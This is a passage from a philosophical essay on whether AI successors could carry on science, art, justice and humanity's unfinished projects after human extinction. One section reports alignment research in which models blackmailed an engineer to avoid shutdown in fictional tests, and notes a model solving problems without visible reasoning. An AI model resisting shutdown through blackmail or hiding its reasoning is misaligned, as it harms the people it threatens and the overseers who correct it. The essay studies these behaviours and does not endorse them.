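A simple calculation brings out how much depends on consciousness. Suppose that successors would certainly reach every height that humanity would have reached. Let *c* be the probability that they are conscious, and let *u* be the value of an unconscious achievement as a fraction of the value of a conscious one. If nobody else is around to appreciate their work, the expected loss from human extinction, on the neutral reading, is

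(1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)(*h* − *p*),

where *h* − *p* is, as before, what humanity would have added. For someone who thinks that neither achiever nor audience has to be conscious, *u* is 1 and the loss is zero. For Moore in his later years, *u* is at or near zero, and the loss depends almost entirely on *c*. Purely for illustration, we can borrow the ends of the range that Chandaria and colleagues report. With *u* at zero, the successors would be expected to make good 80% of the loss if *c* is 0.8, and only 1% if *c* is 0.01.

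Evidence about whether AI successors are conscious could therefore change our assessment of the value of their achievements far more than another mathematical breakthrough could. On many theories of consciousness, a successor's ability to prove brilliant theorems is poor evidence that it experiences anything. If humanity died out before anyone had settled whether the successors were conscious, there might be no one left to discover that they weren't.

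Simply trying to make successors conscious would be a mistake. Chandaria and colleagues recall the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious machines might be able to suffer, and that the suffering could be vast because people can copy such machines and run them at high speed. An attempt to create a conscious audience for science might fail and leave discoveries that no one is aware of, or it might succeed and produce beings whose suffering outweighs the value of everything they discover.

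Humans are the only beings who can follow a difficult proof and whose consciousness nobody seriously doubts. On the neutral reading, this makes human survival important for a reason unrelated to species. As long as some curious people are alive, conscious beings could still come to understand what unconscious machines discover.

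## Whether AI successors would pursue science, art and justice

A successor could be conscious and far better than any human at mathematics and music, yet spend a billion years on something that Parfit's second group would find worthless. Its abilities limit the highest point it could reach, but whether it makes up for the loss from human extinction depends on *o*, the highest point it actually reaches. That depends on its goals as well as its abilities, because nobody writes a great symphony without trying to write music.

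### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting what will happen and choosing effective means to an end. He called this claim the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. One of his examples is an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand that people find this pointless, but it would have a reason to stop only if it cared what people think.

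The words "more or less" allow for exceptions such as a thermostat, which can't aim at a wholly just worldwide community because it can't represent one. A system therefore needs a certain level of intelligence before it can have the goals Parfit hoped for, but that intelligence doesn't give it those goals.

Parfit thought some goals are irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom replies that the man may well be irrational but could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. The orthogonality thesis is about this kind of skill at achieving goals, so Parfit could have accepted it.

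Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no one could build, then argues that physically possible superintelligent agents could also have almost any goal. Both philosophers are mainly concerned with what is possible, and neither shows that a paperclip maker is likely. Today's AI systems learned from vast amounts of human writing, so their goals are hardly a random draw from all possible goals. But if the thesis is true, a successor's intelligence alone is no evidence that it would care about art or justice.

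### What a successor would do because it is useful

Bostrom also argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as better technology, because these help with almost any final goal. The paperclip maker needs metallurgy, and then energy, computing and spacecraft, so it has a practical reason to do a great deal of science.

We can estimate how much with a simple model. Suppose a system has *T* years to make paperclips. It first does nothing but research for *t* years, and then does nothing but production. It will choose *t* to maximize

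(*T* − *t*) × *A*(*t*),

where *A*(*t*) is the level of technology after *t* years of research. If technology starts out improving by 1.5% a year and then slows down as in the model that Bloom and colleagues discuss, the best choice for a very long future is close to

*t* = *T* / (1 + *β*),

where *β* again measures how quickly returns diminish. With *β* at 3.4, as for the US economy, a system with a billion years would spend about 227 million of them on research. That is a lot of science from something that cares only about paperclips. But the result depends on technology having no ceiling. If the best possible technology were only ten times as productive as today's, the system would reach it after about 49,000 years and never do research again.

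An AI built to make paperclips would also be selective about what it studied. It would want to understand steel and stars, but would have little use for the history of the dinosaurs. However, it is hard to predict which knowledge will be useful. Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824 while trying to understand steam engines, and the mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in the uselessness of number theory, which cryptographers later found very useful. A shrewd paperclip maker would know about such cases and do some research with no obvious application. It would stop when it expected further research to leave it with fewer paperclips overall.

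Someone who values knowledge for its own sake need not mind if an AI successor doesn't, because a theorem proved for a practical purpose, such as saving wire, is just as true. The more serious shortfall is in understanding, which the Fields Medal winners regard as the real goal of mathematics. A system whose only goal is reliable prediction can stop at a formula that works, although understanding why it works often helps with the next problem.

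AI successors would have much less practical reason to make art. AI systems now write songs and paint pictures because people ask for them, and that reason would disappear along with the people. Great art has often had practical motives. Bach wrote many of his cantatas because his job in Leipzig required new music for church services, and both his employers and their congregations wanted music. A successor might similarly compose for pay or to impress its rivals, but only if some other successors liked music.

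Justice has more practical uses. Successors with different goals and roughly equal power would have good reason to make and keep agreements, since fighting wastes resources. But this gives them no reason to be just to the weak, who need justice most. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. A successor that cared only about what was useful would have no reason to be gentle either. A single system that controlled everything would have no equals to bargain with.

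### Whether better reasoners would agree

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. A realist may hope that a superintelligence would discover what justice requires, much as it discovers physics, and then act accordingly. In 1984 Parfit had only hoped for agreement in ethics, but in *On What Matters* he claimed that we would have sufficiently similar beliefs about what matters if everyone knew the relevant facts, reflected carefully on the arguments and was free from distorting influences. A superintelligence could come much closer than any human to meeting the first two conditions.

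But agreement about ethics would not be enough to make AI successors pursue justice. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass us in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but he added that its designers would still have to specify its original motivations. Parfit's view seems compatible with this, since he insisted that a fact can be a reason for doing something whether or not it moves anybody to do it. A smoker, for example, can know that he has decisive reasons to quit and still light another cigarette. A successor could therefore write better moral philosophy than Parfit's, and greatly advance the subject, without acting on any of it or treating anyone better.

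The philosopher Sharon Street challenges an earlier step, the assumption that good reasoners would find moral truths at all. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she starts from the premise that natural selection has shaped what people value. We care about our children and return favours at least partly because ancestors who did so had more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions or social insects, we would have started with very different values. Moral realists, who believe that moral truths hold independently of this influence, have to explain how the influence relates to those truths.

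If the way natural selection shaped our values has no relation to moral truth, most of our values are probably mistaken, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to the truth. The other possibility is that the two are related because seeing moral truths helped our ancestors survive, which Street thinks is bad science. Parents who cared for their children had more grandchildren, which explains why caring spread whether or not parents *ought* to care. Careful reflection doesn't help much, because we test each value against others with the same history. Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If so, two beings with different starting points could both reason perfectly and never agree.

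In one realist reply, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection cannot easily explain Sidgwick's principle that the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Caring as much about strangers as about one's own children is a poor way to spread one's genes, so people who accept the principle have probably reached it by reasoning. This seems to me a good defense of the principle, but the principle is too abstract to settle what a just community would look like.

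Training can distort an AI's values, even though an AI has no genes to spread and so escapes the direct evolutionary distortion that Street describes. Developers adjust a model towards whatever scores well in training, and the scores reflect moral truth only as far as the graders' judgments do. When the graders are people, or other models that learned from people, their scores pass on our evolved values. If successors trained this way agreed with us about ethics, their agreement would be weak evidence that any of us were right, and much weaker than agreement from minds that had developed quite separately.

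In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply such arguments to alignment, the project of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They point out that human preferences are not obviously the right target, since humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. A developer who copied human values faithfully could pass on our mistakes for a billion years, while one who left the AI to find better values would rely on the kind of convergence that Street doubts.

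### Children or corporations

In his essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI a good successor if it would be reasonable to hand the world over to it even though it wasn't trying to do what we want. His test is roughly whether we would rather give the AI control than accept a 10% risk of extinction.

Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's interests deserve moral consideration from whether we should be glad if it got what it wanted. Consciousness matters a great deal to the first question but does little to answer the second. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to torment it, but it might still want to cover the galaxy with warehouses.

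Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects that they are comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Optimists imagine machines spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art, but he finds it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Neither he nor I think either comparison is accurate, but the second is a useful corrective to the first. A drinks company employs chemists, pays for music in its advertisements and has rules about fair treatment at work, but it would drop most of this if it stopped being good for business.

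*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarizes Christiano's thought experiment about finding a better successor to humanity than a paperclip maximizer. We simulate the evolution of life until a civilization appears, check what its members are like, and then show them the real world and give them control of it. Beings that evolved in groups and raised young would be more likely than a paperclip maximizer to have something like music and fairness. Christiano also appeals to the golden rule, since we would want another civilization to do the same for us. An obvious objection is that evolution involves vast suffering, which the simulation might reproduce.

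Christiano thinks we should prefer to build an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. An aligned AI would let people think for longer and hand over control later, whereas they could not take control back from a successor that turned out badly.

### How narrow the target is

A successor might need almost exactly the right values to achieve art and justice, or many kinds of values might be enough. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address a more general version of this problem in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, and argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A rich, free and peaceful society could still lose most of that value through a single mistake, such as mistreating digital minds without realizing it was wrong. Past societies made moral mistakes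 on this scale, and most of their members didn't notice.

The target might be narrow if the value of the future is a product of several factors, because a low value for any one of them makes the total low however high the others are. With five factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the average product is 1/32, or about 3%, and the chance of getting more than half of the possible value is less than one in a thousand.

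The ideal goods probably don't combine in this way. If science, art and justice each contributed a third of the value and we added them up, a successor that did superb science and nothing else would make up for a third of the loss, whereas if we multiplied them, it would make up for none of it. Adding seems closer to what most people think. Few of us admire Euripides less because Athens kept slaves, though we admire Athens less. So on the neutral reading, even a cold and unjust successor would probably be better for the ideal goods than an empty planet, provided that someone was conscious of what it discovered. Any suffering it caused would have to be weighed separately.

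In "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), another essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead most people to the right values. Even if it did, people would also have to be motivated to act on those values. They see more promise in a future where only some people have the right values and bargain with everyone else. Such bargaining could also work among AI successors. If one in a thousand loved music and the rest were willing to trade, they might still produce a great deal of it.

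Human descendants could also lack the values needed for a good future. People who worry about AI often say that a small difference in values becomes a huge difference in outcomes once a powerful agent pursues those values to the limit. In "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that humans also differ from one another in what they would value after long reflection. If small differences are that dangerous, a galaxy shaped by my neighbour's values might be almost as worthless, by my standards, as one shaped by an AI that maximizes paperclips. Most of us don't believe this about our neighbours, which is some reason to doubt that a good future requires such a narrow set of values. An essay in Forethought's newsletter, which argues for eventually handing control to AIs that pursue the good, adds that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway,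 so keeping humans in control would not ensure that people in the distant future think like us.

Good values might also lose out later. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) examines whether good values have built-in disadvantages against "locust-like" rivals. If one group of successors uses half its energy for music and another uses all of its energy to grow, the second may end up with most of the galaxy. Enforceable agreements or a strong early lead for the first group could prevent this, but the first successors' love of art would not by itself guarantee that art would last.

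### What training has achieved

Developers can try to shape a successor's values. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes in detail the character the company wants its models to have, and says the company hopes they can "embody the best in humanity". It also says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match these ideals.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about how far such training reaches. It tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate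 fell to about 3%.

A less direct method worked even better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Although the assistant in these conversations faced no dilemma itself, the trained model's misbehaviour on the tests fell to roughly zero. The advice data were also far more efficient, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment than models trained on imitations of the tests. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also persisted after later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

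These results are encouraging for the prospect of successors that care about justice, because they suggest that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But building a just community takes much more than not blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues also think that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A galaxy without any humans would be extremely different from the situations in an assistant's training.

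Jack Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which came from older models and compared methods that generalized well with methods that didn't. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This will make it harder for developers to learn what a model cares about by reading what it writes.

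Researchers make faster progress on faults they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not used, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks exist for deception, but nobody has one for whether a model would keep composing music after humans died out.

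It isn't clear that a model has one settled set of values to pass on. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and compared where models fell on scales such as emotional warmth against rigour. It found that the values Claude expressed varied with the model and the language of the conversation. *The Hot Mess of AI*, also by Anthropic researchers, asks whether failing systems would pursue the wrong goals or act nonsensically, without furthering any goal. A successor that failed in the second way wouldn't pursue science, art, justice or any other goal.

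In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is positive about existing models. He finds the choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want a close call, and would probably pick Claude. He remains very worried about future models, which are the ones that could outlive us.

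An AI can also be safe without being a good successor. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. This would benefit people while they are alive to give instructions, but an AI that had made music only because people asked for it would have no reason to make more after human extinction.

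### Justice among beings with different needs

For humans, progress towards a wholly just worldwide community consists largely of ending hunger, persecution and avoidable early death. AI successors that don't eat or age would have no hunger and perhaps little early death, but it would be strange to call the absence of hunger a moral achievement when it didn't come from feeding hungry people.

AI successors would face their own problems of justice. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss several in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), including what would happen to democracy if voters could copy themselves. If a mind and all its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. Giving each copy a vote would let one faction win every election, but denying them votes would disenfranchise billions of thinking beings. The principle that everyone's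 interests count equally may still be right, but we apply it on the assumption that people are separate and take years to grow up.

Beings with such different needs could therefore make moral progress that we would hardly recognize. They might work out fair rules for copying, or forbid editing anyone's memories without their consent. On the neutral reading, these advances would be better than keeping our laws unchanged, and would count as much as the abolition of slavery if they protected these beings from equally serious wrongs.

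Some of this progress would have to start while people are still here. Degroot (2026) argues in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as aligning AI with humanity's. Dale and Saad raise the possibility that some AI systems have rights that aligning them would inevitably violate. If so, training AI successors to care about justice might violate their rights.

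Designers could avoid many conflicts by making successors that want very little. A society of contented parcel sorters, for example, would have nothing to quarrel or complain about. Hume thought that justice is useful only where people want more than is available, so such a society might never need it. It would contain no injustice, but its members would not have made moral progress, because they would never have had to learn to treat one another fairly.

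## Unfinished human projects and who may finish them

Even if an AI successor were conscious, loved physics and were better at it than anyone who ever lived, it would be taking over work that people had started. Some philosophers think this matters, since extinction is bad partly because it cuts short something already under way. Their idea gives the human-history reading a rationale it has lacked so far. A project belongs to those who are engaged in it, so it may matter who carries it on.

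### A shame if the story stopped

In *On maximizing happiness* (1978), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that only the welfare of actual people, present or future, counts. In his view, it is wrong to create a miserable person because someone will then be miserable. But if we don't create a happy person, nobody misses the happiness, so Bennett didn't think the prospect of a happy life was a reason to create someone. Anyone who agrees with him can't object to Sidgwick's universal celibacy on behalf of the people who would never be born.

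Yet Bennett wanted humanity to go on. In *Unfinished Business*, the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen (2023) quotes Bennett's remark that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", since it had been an exciting story and some of its long-term endeavours were still incomplete. Bennett raised the possibility of a duty to finish important business, but in the end he regarded his attitude as unprincipled, a matter of personal preference. On that view, someone who doesn't care whether the story stops is making no mistake. Parfit needed more than a personal preference, because he thought that extinction would be bad, and not just unwelcome to people who want humanity to continue.

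The American philosopher Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, his review of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, denied that caring about the human future is optional. Adams doubted that it makes sense to rank futures containing different people as better or worse overall, which the theory of beneficence that Parfit sought but did not find was meant to do. He preferred to start from a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects", which he thought the human race generally shares. The network includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for scientific and philosophical knowledge, the development of artistic traditions in all their accidental variety, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. On his view, we have reason to avoid a policy that is likely to hold these projects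 back, even if it will be worse for nobody, as in Parfit's example of a policy that changes who is born.

Adams's list includes all three of Parfit's ideal goods, but as things people are already doing. Adams also cared about how we get to the future, and compared human history with a single life. Most people want more from the rest of their lives than a series of good experiences, and hope that what they do at sixty will connect in some way with what they began at thirty. Adams thought the shape of human history, and its connection with our present and past, matter in a similar way, in addition to the quality of life of some later population. This is close to a plain statement of the human-history reading, and he offered it to oppose the impersonality Parfit recommended.

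Adams thought we owe the human project some loyalty, and that we would owe it respect even if we were beings from another planet who had some understanding of it. So he assumed a difference between members of the project and sympathetic outsiders, but he did not say what makes someone a member. His proposal takes up about two pages, in which he declined to explain why caring about the project isn't optional.

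### Projects with a goal

Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into a reason that others should accept. Unlike Bennett, he thinks that creating a happy person may benefit that person, so he offers unfinished business as one of several explanations of why extinction would be bad. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard use almost the same name for a different claim, that we wrong people who made great sacrifices if we fail to promote the good those sacrifices made possible. Knutzen is sceptical of such debts to the past and sets them aside.

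Knutzen's central distinction is between telic projects, which have a goal that people can approach or complete, and projects that have no such goal. His main example of a telic project is science, whose goal he takes to be a systematic comprehension of nature. Nature may not be fully comprehensible, and minds like ours may be unable to grasp all of it, but we can still tell that we have got further than Ptolemy did. Art has no such goal, he thinks, because nobody is trying to complete painting. He recalls the story that Picasso came out of the Lascaux cave and said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

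Knutzen distinguishes progress-value, the value of moving towards or reaching a worthwhile goal, from perpetuation-value, the value of keeping a good thing going. Samuel Scheffler emphasizes perpetuation-value when he explains our concern for the future by our attachment to what we already value. Extinction would deprive painting only of perpetuation-value, but it would deprive science of both, since it would stop the search before it reached its goal.

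Some works of art do have a definite end. An organ performance of John Cage's *As Slow as Possible* began in Halberstadt, Germany, in 2001 and should end in 2640, so human extinction in 2100 would leave it unfinished in exactly Knutzen's sense. He also allows that art may serve a larger project with a goal, such as understanding human nature. But people who regret the music that nobody will write are seldom thinking of an interrupted work or a larger project. If a thousand composers of Bach's rank never live, the loss is of perpetuation-value, which Knutzen's view doesn't account for.

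Mathematics is harder to classify. The attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis was a telic project that began in 1859 and ended in 2026, but mathematics has no final theorem. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms a computer could list leaves some questions about whole numbers unsettled. Mathematics therefore resembles a long series of telic projects more than a single one.

Progress towards a goal has value only if the goal is worth reaching. Knutzen thinks that a climber's reason to get to the top must come from what the climb would mean or achieve, even though she may feel that she has to finish just because she has started. If starting a task were itself a reason to finish it, we would have a reason to finish counting the grains of sand on a beach as soon as somebody had begun.

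Knutzen also requires that the project already be "up and running". He claims that important endeavours now under way should get further, though people may add new ones as they go. He does not claim that it would be good for the future to contain more or higher achievements. This differs greatly from Parfit's view. If *Homo sapiens* had died out 100,000 years ago, the loss to the ideal goods would have been enormous, because none of the science and art since then would exist. But people had hardly begun any of it, so on Knutzen's view very little would have been left unfinished.

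He argues that we still have a long way to go because most cultural change has been recent and rapid. The transition from Oldowan to Acheulean, two early types of stone tool, took about a million years. By his count, getting from the discovery of cells to gene editing took about 250 years, although Hooke described cells in 1665, so the figure is nearer 350. Change has sped up greatly on either figure, but speed is weak evidence of how far we have left to go, because progress can be fastest just before it ends.

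### Justice and meaning

Parfit counted moral progress among the ideal goods, whereas Knutzen denies that moral goals are reasons for humanity to continue. By moral goods he means those that keep our shared life up to basic standards of decency, such as fairness and the absence of exploitation. Nonmoral goods, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, make life worth living. People who never exist don't need food, so the wish to end hunger is not a reason for humanity to continue, even though feeding everyone may be more important than sending another probe into space. The wish to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason. The goal of justice is likewise conditional: if there are people, their institutions ought to be just.

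According to a summary of his research project from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), Knutzen had earlier planned to examine, among other ideas, the thought that our species' history is mired in evil that calls for resolution. But in the paper he concludes that past evils give us reason to remember them and make amends, not a compelling reason to perpetuate humanity.

This argument is persuasive about hunger, since an empty planet has no hungry people, but less so about Parfit's wholly just worldwide community, which could not exist on an empty planet. Knutzen can reply that we owe justice to people who exist or will exist, and that nobody has a claim to be created so that we can treat them fairly. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether a just community is also valuable in itself, as knowledge may be. Adams presumably thought it was, since he counted the aspiration for a better society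 as part of the human project.

One kind of moral progress, working out which acts are right, counts even on Knutzen's terms because it is an attempt to understand something. Ethics as a subject can therefore be unfinished in the same way as physics, provided that it has answers to find. Parfit based his hopes on this young science.

Knutzen thinks completing physics would be valuable because it would be meaningful, and not only because it would make people better off. He relies on Susan Wolf's argument that a meaningful life is not the same as a happy one. Parents want their child's life to have enough meaning, but few would want it to have as much as possible at the expense of everything else that is good for the child. He then distinguishes two ways humanity's future could be meaningful. If all cultural progress stopped a million years from now, people could still have friends, make art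 and contemplate the quantum world, so the future could contain a great many meaningful lives. But it would lack the kind of meaning that comes from humanity as a whole making progress.

Two hypothetical futures illustrate how this second kind of meaning differs from welfare. In both, ten billion people are alive at any time and all have equally good lives. In the first, humanity lasts a million years and learns almost nothing new. In the second, it lasts 100,000 years and completes physics. The first future contains ten times as much welfare, yet many people would be somewhat drawn to the second. Knutzen infers from cases like this that we can have a reason to choose the more meaningful future for its own sake.

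However, readers may be drawn to the short future because they think knowledge is good in itself, in which case they would be drawn to it just as strongly if its inhabitants had started physics from scratch. So the example supports the final value of knowledge better than the value of finishing what somebody has begun. Knutzen also admits that he has not shown that we can extend the concept of meaning from individual lives to the history of a species, or explained how to trade meaning against welfare. He claims only that meaning has some weight, even if welfare almost always outweighs it.

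### The relay race

The beginning of a project matters more if the people who work on it are seen as a team. Knutzen imagines a relay race that has a vast number of runners and lasts several lifetimes. The early runners die before anyone finishes, but if their team wins, they have won too. Many people share the achievement when one person sets foot on the moon. Similarly, a physicist who dies this year could share in a theory that someone completes in 2400, if she contributed to the work that led to it.

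Knutzen thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care about future science mainly because of our own small contribution to it. Someone who can contribute nothing may still hope that people finish the work. He also doesn't think of humanity as a being with interests of its own. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is anything more than its members. His view is impersonal in the sense that it doesn't matter which particular people continue the work.

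These remarks fit together well as long as only humans can continue the work. If others could continue it, the remarks don't settle whether it matters who finishes. If all that matters is that somebody understands nature, it makes no difference who does, and the relay comparison only illustrates that science takes a long time. If it matters that humans do, we need a reason to care about humanity's success in particular, and Knutzen has played down the most obvious one, that each of us would share in it.

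### After the finish

Total happiness has no natural limit, since there could always be more happy people. Someone who only adds up happiness should prefer one enormous generation to a trillion smaller ones if the total is higher. The value of completing a project, by contrast, requires a history with earlier and later stages, and it has an upper limit because a finished project can't be taken any further. Knutzen accepts that if humanity finished all its worthwhile telic projects (those with an end point) and then died out, no value of this kind would be lost.

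This sounds implausible, because it would surely still be terrible if everyone died the day after physicists completed physics. Knutzen replies that extinction can be bad for several reasons, and he is describing only one. The lost happiness and the lost music would still count. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts those other losses, but it is less help to philosophers who agree with Bennett that unlived happy lives are no loss. They hoped that unfinished projects would explain why extinction is bad without appealing to such lives, and once those projects were finished they would need another explanation, such as perpetuation-value. They could point out that people will probably have started new projects by then, but Knutzen's view gives no reason to start one, since only projects already under way count.

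The achievements argument has a similar limit if only the peak counts, because extinction would be no loss once humanity had reached the highest point it ever would. But before then, Parfit's second group would count the loss of any higher achievement, including ones nobody has yet thought of attempting.

Adams called the quests for scientific and philosophical understanding "potentially endless", which seems to conflict with a finish line. But an endless project can still have a limited value. Suppose that completing science would have the value *V*, and that each century of work halves the distance that remains. The loss from extinction after *n* centuries is then

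*V* / 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

which never reaches zero but is less than 0.1% of *V* after ten centuries. If instead every answer raises a new question that is just as important, the loss never shrinks at all. Knutzen's result that late extinction would cost nothing therefore depends on what science turns out to be like, and nobody knows whether its important questions will run out.

### A pattern that nobody sees

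Knutzen raises another objection himself. Suppose people form a long chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it from there, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. Forming the chain is pointless. If the progress of culture is supposed to matter apart from anyone's welfare, it may be only a larger pattern of the same sort, and equally pointless.

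Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but suspects it assumes that only welfare can give an activity a point, which he denies. This is not quite fair to the critic, who can think that knowledge is valuable whether or not it makes people happier and still see no value in a shape that nobody notices. Knutzen does better when he describes how science differs from the lights. Science aims at something of real value, people achieve things together in it, taking part can give meaning to their lives, and they can understand it and care about it.

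These differences show that science isn't pointless, but they don't quite show that its *history* matters. Two civilizations could both reach a full understanding of nature, one by completing a search that earlier generations began thousands of years before, and the other within a single generation. They would know the same things. The first would also have a pattern of work across generations, but that could look uncomfortably like the chain of lights.

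Adams's comparison with a single life suggests an answer. A woman who finishes the novel she began twenty years ago has something she would lack if a friend had written an equally good one for her. Part of the difference is again a shape in time, but she can see that shape. Scientists can see theirs too. A physicist who solves a problem that defeated Einstein knows that it defeated him, and is all the more pleased. The people involved can see such a pattern as long as they know some history.

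The worry returns if the machines that finish a human project are unconscious, because nobody would then know that it had been finished. Knutzen suggests that a collective process may be meaningful only if enough individuals find it so, though not everyone has to. Past generations of scientists found physics meaningful, but it is hard to believe that their enthusiasm would give a point to discoveries nobody was aware of.

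### Three ways to complete physics

Knutzen does not discuss artificial successors. He describes further progress in science as the work of "future human beings" who continue what earlier people began. To test whether those who continue it must be human, suppose that humanity dies out before completing physics, and that other conscious beings later arrive at a complete theory and understand it. Suppose also that only one complete theory is possible, so that whoever finishes physics learns the same thing.

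If aliens who have never heard of us finish physics, then on the neutral reading physics has lost nothing. But they have made our project redundant rather than finished it. If two groups of doctors set out to rid an island of malaria and one succeeds, the other has nothing left to do, although it didn't succeed. The doctors in the second group should be delighted if they wanted an island without malaria, but they will be disappointed if they wanted to be the ones who got rid of it. Physicists usually want both to know the answer and to find it themselves, so being beaten to a discovery hurts even when the answer is beautiful.

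Knutzen's view of unfinished business has an advantage over the neutral reading. If an advanced civilization elsewhere has already made every discovery our physicists could make, the neutral reading implies that they have nothing to add. On Knutzen's view they would still have something to finish, because the aliens' success would not have brought human beings any closer to understanding nature.

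If the aliens found our papers, learned to read them and used them to complete physics, their case would partly resemble that of Copernicus. He took up Ptolemy's problem some fourteen centuries later, working from the *Almagest* in a very different society. Nobody chose him as Ptolemy's successor, but historians still describe both men as contributors to astronomy. If Copernicus continued Ptolemy's project by taking up the same problem and building on his work, it is hard to see why the aliens wouldn't be continuing ours, unless it matters that Copernicus and Ptolemy were both human.

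How the aliens use the papers matters a good deal. If they had already completed physics and kept our journals in a museum, our project would be as redundant as before. If they needed our results to solve a problem they were stuck on, they would be finishing something we had begun as well as something of their own, since one discovery can complete two projects. If humanity had died out in 1700 and the aliens had learned from Newton only what they would have worked out within a week, our share in the achievement would be very small. The comparison with a relay hides this difference in contribution, because every member of the winning team gets the same medal.

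An AI trained on our papers would depend on them far more deeply than the aliens would. Human physics would have shaped how it thinks, and people might have built it specifically to continue their research. While people are alive, it may be unclear whether such a system is a participant in the project or a tool that the participants use. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could at least say that a human mathematician had guided the work. After extinction, nobody would be left to use the tool, so either the AI is a participant or the project has ended.

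The AI's motives may matter less than they seem to. A relay runner who cares only about the prize money still runs for her team, and many human scientists have worked for money, fame or a better weapon. An AI that completed physics only to make more paperclips could finish the project, as long as it was trying to answer the questions physicists had asked. But it would also have to understand the answer. Knutzen takes the goal of science to be understanding, so a correct theory that the AI could use but no one understood would leave the project unfinished.

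| Who completes physics after human extinction | If taking up the work is enough to join the team | If only humans can be on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens who never heard of us | Our project is redundant | Our project is redundant |
| Aliens who needed our papers | They finish our project | Our project is redundant |
| An AI trained on our papers | It finishes our project, if it understands the theory | Our project is redundant |

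### Who is on the team

People can contribute to science without being chosen in advance, unlike in a relay race, where a spectator who picks up a dropped baton and crosses the line doesn't win for the team. When Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, wrote to the mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913, he had no degree or academic post, and he had unknowingly rediscovered a good deal of existing mathematics. He was contributing to mathematics because he worked on its problems and offered results that others could check and use, and he didn't need anyone to pass the work on to him.

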